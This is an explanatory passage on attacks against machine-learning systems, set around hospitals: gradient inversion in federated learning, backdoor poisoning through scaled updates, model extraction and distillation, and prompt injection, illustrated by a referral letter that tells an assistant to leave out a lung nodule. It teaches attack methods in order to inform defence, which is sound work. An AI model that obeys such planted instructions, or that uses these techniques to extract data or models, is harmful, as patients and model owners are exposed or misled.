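Eight copies multiplied the score by about 80, so removing seven of them would eliminate most of the effect. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced training text about a tenth as often and were at least as accurate. But deduplication does not protect a text that appears only once, and a program that looks only for exact repeats misses copies with small differences. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the passages they had extracted and found no exact match for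 61% of them, but they found many of these when they ignored capitalization and punctuation.

Output filters compare a model's answer with a list of protected texts and block matches. Google's filter often stopped Gemini partway through a book, but Ahmed and colleagues still recovered most of *Harry Potter* from the model. A filter for exact matches misses slightly altered copies, while a stricter one blocks legitimate quotations. The provider also has to keep a copy of everything on the list, which works poorly for patients' records. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

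Private training limits what the parameters can reveal, whatever prompt the attacker uses. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters using clipped and noisy gradients, with values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each planted text. No memorisation score exceeded 0.006, and they extracted nothing. At the higher values of ε, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, so the evidence there is experimental and a better attack might overturn it. As with pre-trained image models, the guarantee also does not cover anyone whose details were in the original training data.

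Private training limits the effect of each record on the model. Where Feldman's premises hold, the model must therefore lose accuracy on rare diseases unless the hospitals can find more patients who have them.

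## Sharing model updates instead of data

Hospitals that each have too few patients with a rare disease to train a model alone can use federated learning to train one together without pooling their records. In each round, every hospital trains the server's current model on its own records and sends back an update containing its proposed change to each parameter. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and applies the result to the model. If five hospitals with the same number of records propose increasing a parameter by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the server increases it by 0.10.

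In the simplest version, FedSGD, each hospital calculates one gradient on one batch of records. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each hospital takes several training steps before sending an update, so it sends updates less often.

The records stay in the hospital, but the update is calculated from them, and the server may be able to work backwards. In the toy diagnostic model, the first patient's gradient was −2 for w and −1 for b. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2, the patient's blood marker. The server can then run the model on that marker, get the score of 0.5, and solve 2 × (0.5 − y) = −1 to find the patient's diagnosis, y = 1.

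### Dividing one gradient by another

This division works on any linear layer with a bias. Each unit in such a layer computes:

z = w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ + b

Let e, the unit's error, be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising wᵢ slightly raises z by xᵢ times as much, while raising b raises z by the same amount. Therefore:

gradient for wᵢ = e × xᵢ

gradient for b = e

Each unit's weight gradient is its error multiplied by the layer's input, and its bias gradient is the error itself, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. If a unit's weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0) and its bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (0.6/0.2, 1.0/0.2) = (3, 5). In the first layer of a network, the input is the patient's record.

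Averaging over a batch obscures this. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 2), with an error of 0.6. That record's weight gradient is (0.6, 1.2), so the averages are (0.6, 1.1) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average now gives (1.5, 2.75), a mixture that matches neither patient. Each unit mixes the same records in different proportions, as several microphones pick up the same voices at different volumes. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes an earlier method, the Cocktail Party Attack, that treats the problem as separating such signals.

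### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Where division does not work, the server can search for an input that would have produced the update. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced this method in 2019:

choose x′ to minimise: the distance between the gradient on x′ and the observed gradient

The server starts with random noise as its guess, x′. It calculates the gradient that this guess would produce, compares it with the hospital's, and adjusts the guess to bring the two closer. Attackers often make the search favor smooth images. The search can fail because it gets stuck on a poor guess, or because many different inputs would produce nearly the same gradient.

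### Exact recovery from a batch

Many networks use ReLU units, which often output zero. When a unit outputs zero for a record, that record adds nothing to the unit's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a unit, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient therefore recovers that record exactly. *SPEAR* (2024) also used these zeros to separate the records in whole batches.

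Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, go further by subtracting each recovered record's contribution from the gradients. In the example above, suppose a second unit responds only to the first record and reveals (3, 5). The server runs this record through its own copy of the model and finds that it contributed (0.3, 0.5) to the first unit's average weight gradient and 0.1 to its average bias gradient. Subtracting these contributions leaves (0.3, 0.6) and 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives the other record, (1, 2). To calculate a record's contribution, the server needs its label, so it tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed gradient. If no label does, the supposed record is a mixture of records, and the server discards it.

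A passive server follows the protocol and only reads the updates, while an active server alters the model it sends out. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested both on a two-layer network with 1,000 units in the first layer, using a single gradient step. Their active server changed the biases in that layer so that some units would respond to very few records. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs recovered when the active server had no sample data.

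| Batch size | Passive server | Active server |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 94.7% | 100% |
| 300 | 11.9% | 98.0% |
| 600 | 1.9% | 58.9% |

By their account, the best earlier passive method, *SPEAR++* (2025), could handle at most about 65 records with a layer of this width. But the newer attack's passive results depended heavily on the data. With batches of 128, it recovered every image from one set of small photographs and only 1.7% of handwritten digits. The paper's abstract refers to an honestly trained network, but the passive tests used random starting parameters and did not cover FedAvg.

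Unusual records were recovered first, because they activate units that respond to little else. In one batch of 256 images, the process recovered 61, most of them atypical, before it stalled. In a hospital's batch, patients with the rarest conditions might be the most exposed.

### Recovering text

A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, only the vectors of tokens in the batch receive a gradient, so an attacker who sees a hospital's update can tell which words its letters contained. The attacker has to work out the order of the words from the gradients of other layers.

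*DAGER* (2024) recovers text exactly by testing which tokens fit the gradient of an attention layer, a part of the network that combines information from different tokens. That gradient is built from the vectors of the tokens in the batch. If each vector has three entries and the batch has two tokens, the gradient defines a plane that contains both vectors, and almost every other token's vector lies off it. With three tokens, combinations of the vectors usually fill the whole space, so every token passes the test. The method fails once the batch has about as many tokens as each vector has entries. It also fails if the hospital adds noise, because the correct tokens' vectors no longer lie exactly on the plane.

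In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the strict test with a search for the tokens nearest the plane. They attacked single gradients from Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, computed on sequences of 16 tokens. The table shows how much the recovered tokens overlapped with the originals, where 100 is a perfect match. Noise is the standard deviation of the random number added to each entry of the gradient.

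| Sequences in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero at every noise level tested. In a separate test, the model's accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. Hospitals could perhaps have added ten times the strongest noise in the table with little loss of accuracy, but Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack at that level.

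A curious hospital can attempt the same attack without controlling the server. It receives the new parameters after each round, works out the average update, and removes its own share:

average of the others = (n × overall average − own update) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of hospitals, all with equal weight. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) used this average to recover other clients' sentences. The attack proposes candidate sentences, checks whether each one's gradient is present in the average, subtracts the gradients it finds, and repeats. In one test, four other clients each trained a small language model on 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and subtraction raised the total to 100. The number of tokens in this batch was 2.7 times the number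 of entries in each of the model's vectors, well beyond DAGER's limit.

On longer texts, the attack's precision falls below the 100% reported in the abstract. On emails, a fifth of the sentences it returned as recovered were wrong with a limit of 64 tokens, and a third with a limit of 96. Clipping the gradients made no difference, but adding noise reduced recovery to zero at every level tested. This does not prove that noise makes sharing gradients safe, because noise had also stopped DAGER completely before Kalikman and colleagues found another way to use the same information.

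Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery was the same in 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of local training steps. But their equations assume that every client calculates its gradient at the parameters the server sent. If long local training moves a client's parameters far from those values, the total change is no longer close to a multiple of one gradient.

### Whether realistic training prevents recovery

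Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that a passive server is unlikely to recover images from modern models by gradient matching. Most of them work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software. They gave the attacker a batch of one image, a single training step and the correct label. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch turned its reconstruction almost entirely into noise. The attack also failed against three object detectors under ordinary training.

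Small design choices affected whether the attack worked. ResNet-18, an older network, leaked when each normalisation step came before the convolution (the step that scans the image for patterns) and resisted the attack when it came after. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalising an image by its own statistics often makes the gradient harder to invert, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause.

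These results do not rule out the exact attacks. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exploited a first layer in which every unit receives the whole input. In their passive test on a table of phone-sensor measurements, they recovered every record in batches of 64. The modern image classifiers do not begin with such a layer, but networks that process blood results and other tables often do, so the hospitals' blood results may be more exposed than their scans.

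The scans may not be safe either. Valadi and colleagues tested each setting on one target and excluded active servers and attackers with a learned model of typical images. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems resemble the designs they found vulnerable. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers have underestimated the danger for text. Its attack also addresses dropout, a common training method that disturbs the gradient by randomly switching off parts of the network.

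The dispute has already affected hospitals. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the shared parameters might expose patients' information, and the project was not extended. The model used tabular data, so tests on photographs cannot show whether the regulator was too cautious.

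### Updates from malicious clients

A dishonest hospital can do more than train on false records, because it can send any update it likes. Suppose the hospital that would have sent 0.12 wants the average change to be −0.20 instead of 0.10. The other four updates add up to 0.38, so it sends −1.38:

(0.38 − 1.38) / 5 = −0.20

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker could replace the shared model with a backdoored one in a single round by sending a scaled update. The attacker multiplies the desired change by roughly the number of clients, so that it keeps its intended size after the updates are averaged.

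The server can take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter instead of the mean. Krum, a rule that Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total.

| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated among n | Limit for five hospitals | Result when one sends −1.38 |
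|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0 | −0.20 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the k highest and k lowest values | At most k, where k is less than n/2 | 1 if k = 1 | 0.09 |
| Median | Fewer than n/2 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Krum | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | 1 | 0.09 or 0.10 |

These rules limit the damage, but an attacker can still hide a harmful update within normal variation. If the dishonest hospital sends 0.08 instead of 0.12, the mean falls from 0.10 to 0.092 and the median from 0.10 to 0.09. The 0.08 doesn't stand out, because an honest hospital sent the same number. Small shifts can add up over many parameters and rounds. In 2019, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg used this approach against several robust rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean. By controlling fewer than a quarter of the clients, they could seriously reduce a model's accuracy or plant a backdoor.

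Differences between honest hospitals make the problem harder. Suppose a specialist lung clinic honestly sends 0.40 while the others send 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. The mean is 0.156, but the median is 0.10 and hardly reflects the clinic's patients. A more tolerant rule would give the clinic's update more influence, but it would also let an attacker shift the result further.

Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi showed that robust rules can fail when clients have different data, even if no client is malicious. They propose averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the rule, which makes the inputs more alike. However, one attacker then corrupts a whole group. If two of ten clients are malicious and the server averages updates in pairs, the attackers can corrupt two of the five groups, raising the share of corrupt inputs from 20% to 40%.

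Attacks on federated training can also look more dangerous in experiments than they are in practice. Valadi and colleagues cite a study by Virat Shejwalkar and others, which found that several poisoning attacks did much less harm under realistic conditions. An attacker may control only a tiny share of the clients in a service with millions of phones, but a single dishonest hospital makes up 20% of a group of five.

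### Hiding each update inside a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. Suppose hospital A has an update of 0.10 and hospital B one of 0.08. They agree on a secret random number, 37.42, which A adds and B subtracts:

A sends 0.10 + 37.42 = 37.52

B sends 0.08 − 37.42 = −37.34

sum = 0.18

The two masks cancel, and the server divides the sum by two to get the average. In the protocol that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, every pair of clients shares a mask for each parameter. The calculations wrap round at a fixed large number, like hours on a clock, so a masked update looks random. If a client disconnects, the others can help the server remove the leftover masks.

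Secure aggregation does not hide what the sum reveals. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's exactly. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues also needs only the average. An active server can also keep the clients' data separable within the sum. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack called LOKI in which the server sends each client a differently configured model so that their weight gradients do not mix. Clients could detect this by comparing hashes of the models they receive. Adding noise for differential privacy would limit what the sum reveals but would also reduce accuracy.

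The masks also protect a dishonest hospital. Once masked, an update of −1.38 looks as random as any other, so the server cannot calculate a median, a trimmed mean or the distances that Krum needs. It can recover only the sum of the five updates, −1.00. Even if that sum looks suspicious, the server cannot tell which hospital caused it.

### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptographers have proposed ways to restore some of this inspection. A zero-knowledge proof shows the server that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about the value. RoFL, a system by Hidde Lycklama and colleagues, uses such proofs to show that each update is within a size limit. If the limit in the example is 0.15, the dishonest hospital cannot send −1.38. The lowest value it can send is −0.15, which makes the average 0.046 instead of 0.10. However, the specialist clinic would have to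 shrink its honest update from 0.40 to 0.15, and a dishonest update of 0.08 would still pass.

EIFFeL, a system that Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2022, can enforce more general checks, such as whether an update points in roughly the same direction as a trusted one. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, it trained a model that recognised handwritten digits as accurately as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The checks take more computation for models with more parameters.

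Other designs reveal a little more to the server. Jinhyun So, Başak Güler and Salman Avestimehr proposed a protocol in which clients work on encoded pieces of one another's updates and the server learns only the distances between the updates. The server can use these distances to apply a selection rule like Krum, but the protocol then has the same difficulty as Krum with hospitals whose patients differ.

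In FedGT, Marvin Xhemrishi and colleagues instead let the server see the sums for several overlapping groups of clients. If the only two suspicious groups are hospitals A, B and C and hospitals C, D and E, then C is the likely attacker. Smaller groups make a malicious client easier to identify, but each sum combines fewer hospitals' records, so it is easier to invert.

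## Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. Hospitals in a federated group don't need to do this because they already hold the model's parameters, but an outside clinic that pays to use the finished model sees only its answers. A copy may save a competitor the cost of training, or help an attacker with evasion or with recovering patients' records.

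The attacker may want the exact parameters, a copy that agrees with the original on nearly every input, or a copy that is as good at the task. Suppose the hospitals' model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test scans as ill or healthy. A copy that agrees with it on every scan makes the same ten mistakes. Another copy could classify 92 correctly and still disagree with the original on 18 scans, if its eight mistakes are on different scans from the original's ten. A competitor would prefer the second copy, but someone looking for scans that the original misclassifies would prefer the first.

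Even an attacker who copies a model's answers exactly may not recover its original weights. In a network of ReLU units, doubling the weights and bias that feed a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it changes no answer, so the attacker cannot tell the two versions apart by querying them.

Someone who steals the model file gets every parameter at once, whatever the model's size, without querying the model. In March 2023, the parameters of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers, a leak that limits on queries would not have prevented.

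### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy exactly. With two inputs, it computes:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The attacker can reverse the second step, because z is the natural logarithm of probability / (1 − probability). Three queries are then enough.

| Input | Probability | z | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
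| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w₁ + b = 3, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w₂ + b = 0, so w₂ = −1 |

A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so the attacker needs d + 1 queries that give independent equations. For an image with 3,072 values, that is 3,073 queries. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic model on Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

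Rounding makes the copy less exact. A reported probability of 0.953 could be anything from 0.9525 to 0.9535, which puts z between 2.998 and 3.021. If the service rounded to one decimal place, it would return 1.0, and z could be any number above 2.94. The attacker can recover some of the lost precision by choosing inputs with probabilities near 0.5, where the same rounding error changes z less than a fifth as much as at 0.953.

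If the service returns only "ill" or "healthy", the attacker looks for the points where the answer changes. In the example, the answer is "ill" at (0, 0) and "healthy" at (−1, 0). Each test of the midpoint halves the gap, so ten more queries locate the change at (−0.5, 0) to within a thousandth. A similar search along the other axis finds a change at (0, 1). Since z is zero at both points, w₁ = 2b and w₂ = −b. The attacker then knows that the weights and bias are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 1, but not their size. Weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 2 would give the same diagnoses but different probabilities. Returning only labels therefore hides the model's confidence and makes the attacker send at least ten times as many queries, but the attacker can still reproduce the diagnoses.

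### Corners in a network's output

A ReLU network's output along a line of inputs consists of straight segments that meet at corners, where some unit switches on or off. The attacker queries points along the line and compares the slopes between them to narrow down the location of each corner.

Suppose the score rises at rates of 1 and 2 with respect to two inputs on one side of a corner, and at rates of 4 and 6 on the other. The difference, (3, 4), comes from the unit that switched, so the weights feeding that unit are in the ratio 3 : 4. If the corner passes through (1, 0.5), the unit's total input is zero there:

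3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + bias = 0

On this scale the bias is −5. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and attack the second layer in a similar way.

The attacker still doesn't know the unit's sign, because the unit may have switched on and started adding (3, 4) or switched off and stopped subtracting it. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs, far too many to try.

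In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used corners to copy a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries. The copy's scores differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. For deeper networks, however, their method had to search through the combinations of signs, and the work doubled with each added unit. In 2023, Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced that search with a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. In 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, they recovered the signs for an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

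These attacks use precise scores. An attacker who sees only labels can instead trace the boundary between two classes, which bends wherever a unit switches on or off. At the 2025 Eurocrypt conference, Carlini and others presented a polynomial-time attack of this kind that recovered nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that copying a model from its labels alone does not always take polynomial time. Some units are on for almost every input, so the attacker may never see them switch. A single such unit can stop the attack, and ignoring it leaves a significant error in the copy. Seeing it switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. The paper proposes a way around the problem that works across several layers. *Normal Alignment*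 (2026) claims to recover all the signs exactly from labels in polynomial time, but this is only one step of the attack and does not by itself solve the problem of units that rarely switch.

Earlier attacks also required the attacker to know the number and size of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove this requirement. The hospitals should take these attacks seriously for a small model of blood results, but a large language model has thousands of times as many parameters as any of the networks above.

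### The hidden dimension of a language model

Part of a large model can still be exposed. At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Here h is the list of d numbers and W is a matrix with one row per token. The number d is the model's hidden dimension. It is a rough guide to the model's size, and companies often keep it secret.

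Suppose d is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. Three prompts might give these scores:

(2, 1, 3, 1)

(1, 3, 4, −2)

(5, 5, 10, 0)

The third list is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, because only two numbers vary inside the model. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. Any two of these lists form such a set, but all three do not, so the rank of this matrix of scores is 2, the hidden dimension. With a real model, the attacker collects more lists than the suspected dimension. Rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact mixture of the others, so the attacker looks for the point where the part of each new list that is not a mixture of earlier ones suddenly becomes tiny.

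Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's service returned only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the scores of all tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added the same large bias to a handful of tokens, which pushed them to the top of the list. The differences between these tokens' log-probabilities equal the differences between their original scores. The researchers then repeated this with other tokens, keeping one token in every batch as a reference, and so recovered all the scores relative to that token.

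"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's Ada model and 2,048 for Babbage. For under $20, its attack also recovered the whole last layer of both models, up to an unknown mixing of the layer's columns. The attack found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but the paper withholds the number at OpenAI's request. It estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which perform most of a model's computation.

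OpenAI and Google then changed their services. OpenAI stopped customers from using the bias to alter the log-probabilities they received. As a result, honest developers could no longer use the bias to compare the scores of a fixed set of answers, such as "benign" and "malignant", when those answers were not already among the most likely.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation aims only for a copy with similar skills. A model called the student trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in 2015 as a way to compress large models. For a logistic student trained with the usual loss for probabilities, each weight's gradient is:

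(student's probability − teacher's probability) × input

If the student gives 0.6, the teacher gives 0.9 and the input is 2, the gradient is −0.6. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but with the label (0 or 1) in place of the teacher's probability. The teacher's probability can be more informative than a label because it distinguishes a clear case from a doubtful one.

The hospitals could use this calculation to shrink their own model for a phone app, and a competitor with a clinic's account could use the same calculation to imitate the model without permission. With language models, the student usually trains on the teacher's written answers. Step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts.

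### Accusations between companies

In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). The most detailed claims come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and does not sell access to them in China. It published figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each company.

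| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The September report also accuses SenseTime of buying logged conversations from resellers. The periods in the table differ, so it can't be used to rank the companies by rate. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used some of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.

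In February, Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, payment patterns, request metadata, and reports from unnamed partners. It says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In the September report, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saving exchanges for training. One request contained footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. If this account is right, distillation also exposed the customers' data to a company they had not chosen to deal with.

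In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the Chinese government probably knew. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

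The accused companies have said little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said that such accusations had "no factual or legal basis". AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the Foreign Ministry called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, commented after an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors.

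Outsiders cannot check most of this because they would need the American companies' account logs and the Chinese companies' training data, neither of which is public. In July, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The agencies' advisory adds official weight, but it also has problems. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but R1 came out early that year. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose parameters OpenAI lets anyone download. The advisory also says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's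 traffic as going mostly to its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. These discrepancies do not show that the broader accusation is false. Anthropic's account is specific and consistent enough to make large-scale use of Claude by the named companies likely. How much that use improved their models is much less certain. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these, but that research did not measure gains in Kimi or Qwen.

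### Defences and honest users

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries from one account. At 1,000 queries a day, the three million used to copy the digit classifier would take more than eight years, although the 3,073 for a logistic model would take only four days. Attackers can get around the limit by spreading queries over many accounts. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba's busiest day average about 860 exchanges per account. A limit of 100 a day would have raised the number of accounts needed from about 3,500 to 30,000, but it would also have blocked programmers whose software sends hundreds of requests a day. The requests reported for Moonshot would be harder for any limit to stop. Almost 300,000 requests over ten days from 5,380 accounts is fewer than six per account per day, about what a casual user might send.

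Providers can try to detect copying by looking for suspicious patterns. Attacks that search for corners send long series of closely spaced, unnatural inputs, which a detector can recognise. Distillation uses ordinary questions, so Anthropic looks for similar requests across coordinated accounts. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones would flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 honest ones.

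The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. An identity check takes some of an honest customer's time and reduces her privacy. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, which would be worse for a doctor flagged by mistake, because she would receive a degraded answer without knowing it. Anthropic says it wants its countermeasures to leave legitimate customers unaffected, but its February announcement gives no measurements.

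Giving less detail makes each answer less useful for copying. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference that lets the service retrieve the full version later. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that the reasoning depends on. These measures also restrict honest users, who cannot inspect the full reasoning to find a mistake, and developers, who have less freedom to correct or shorten a long conversation.

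A watermark may provide evidence of copying afterwards, though it does not prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and makes its model slightly favour one half. If ordinary text uses favoured tokens 50% of the time, 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be strong evidence of the watermark. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on watermarked text can learn a weak form of the same preference. A student that chose favoured tokens 52% of the time would produce about 5,200 in 10,000, four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected in ordinary text.

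Rewording the answers before training weakens this signal, as Wang and Luan note of text watermarks in general. A stronger preference survives rewording better but distorts the text more, and computer code and lists of measurements leave little room for it. A trace in a student also doesn't prove that its developer queried the teacher. People post language models' answers on the web, so a model trained on web pages could pick up the watermark even if its developer never used the teacher.

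## Instructions hidden in data that a language model reads

Copying a model can take thousands of queries, but someone who only wants to change a report it drafts may just have to write a letter. The hospitals' assistant, a language model, works from a single sequence of tokens. The sequence contains the hospitals' rules, the doctor's request, any documents the software has retrieved, and the report so far:

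probability of the next token = f(rules, request, documents, report so far)

The model's parameters determine the function f, and any part of the input sequence can affect its output. If a referral letter mentions a penicillin allergy, the probability that the assistant recommends penicillin might fall from 60% to 1%. The assistant can also use a guideline published yesterday, without retraining, if the guideline is included in the sequence. But the letter could contain an instruction to leave a lung nodule out of the report. Training has made the model good at following instructions, and it receives this one in the same sequence as the doctor's.

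Placing such text in the input is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on tests of its flagship model, distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the user tries to override the operator's or developer's rules. In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in content such as a letter or a web page to make the model do something the user did not ask for.

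Neither form changes the model's parameters. Planted training text can affect every later user, whereas an injected instruction normally stops working once the letter is no longer in the input. A letter can also mislead the assistant without giving it instructions, for example by falsely claiming that last year's scan was clear. Ignoring every instruction in the letter would not prevent this.

### "Forward this to accounts"

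The wording of an instruction does not by itself determine whether it is an attack. For example, an email might say "forward this to accounts" when the user has asked the assistant for a summary of new emails. Forwarding the email would go beyond that request. The line is an indirect injection if the sender wrote it to exploit the assistant. If a colleague wrote it for the user to read, it is not an attack, but the assistant would be making the same mistake by forwarding the email. If the user had instead asked the assistant to handle invoices as the senders request, forwarding it would be correct. An email that merely gives false bank details for an invoice is a false document, not an injection.

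The assistant has to work out how much authority the user meant to hand over, which gets harder as the user leaves more open. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured this effect on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. On banking tasks, its attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully.

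### The comparison with databases

Database programmers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A hospital's software might look up a patient with this command:

SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'Okafor'

If the software pastes whatever someone types between the quotation marks, the typed text can include a quotation mark of its own. The database then treats the name as finished and may run the rest as a command. This is SQL injection, named after the query language. A parameterised query prevents it:

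SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = ?

The database receives the structure of the command separately from the name. Whatever the name contains, the database only compares it with stored names.

Language model software uses similar-looking labels to mark each part of the input as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool. However, the model learns from examples how much weight to give these labels, and nothing in the calculation stops text labelled as a tool's output from affecting the next token. Blocking that effect entirely would also prevent the assistant from using the referral letter.

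In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the parameterised query for SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older type of flaw in which someone without privileges gets a privileged program to act for them. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on unprotected databases, and he fears a similar wave as companies add language models to their software.

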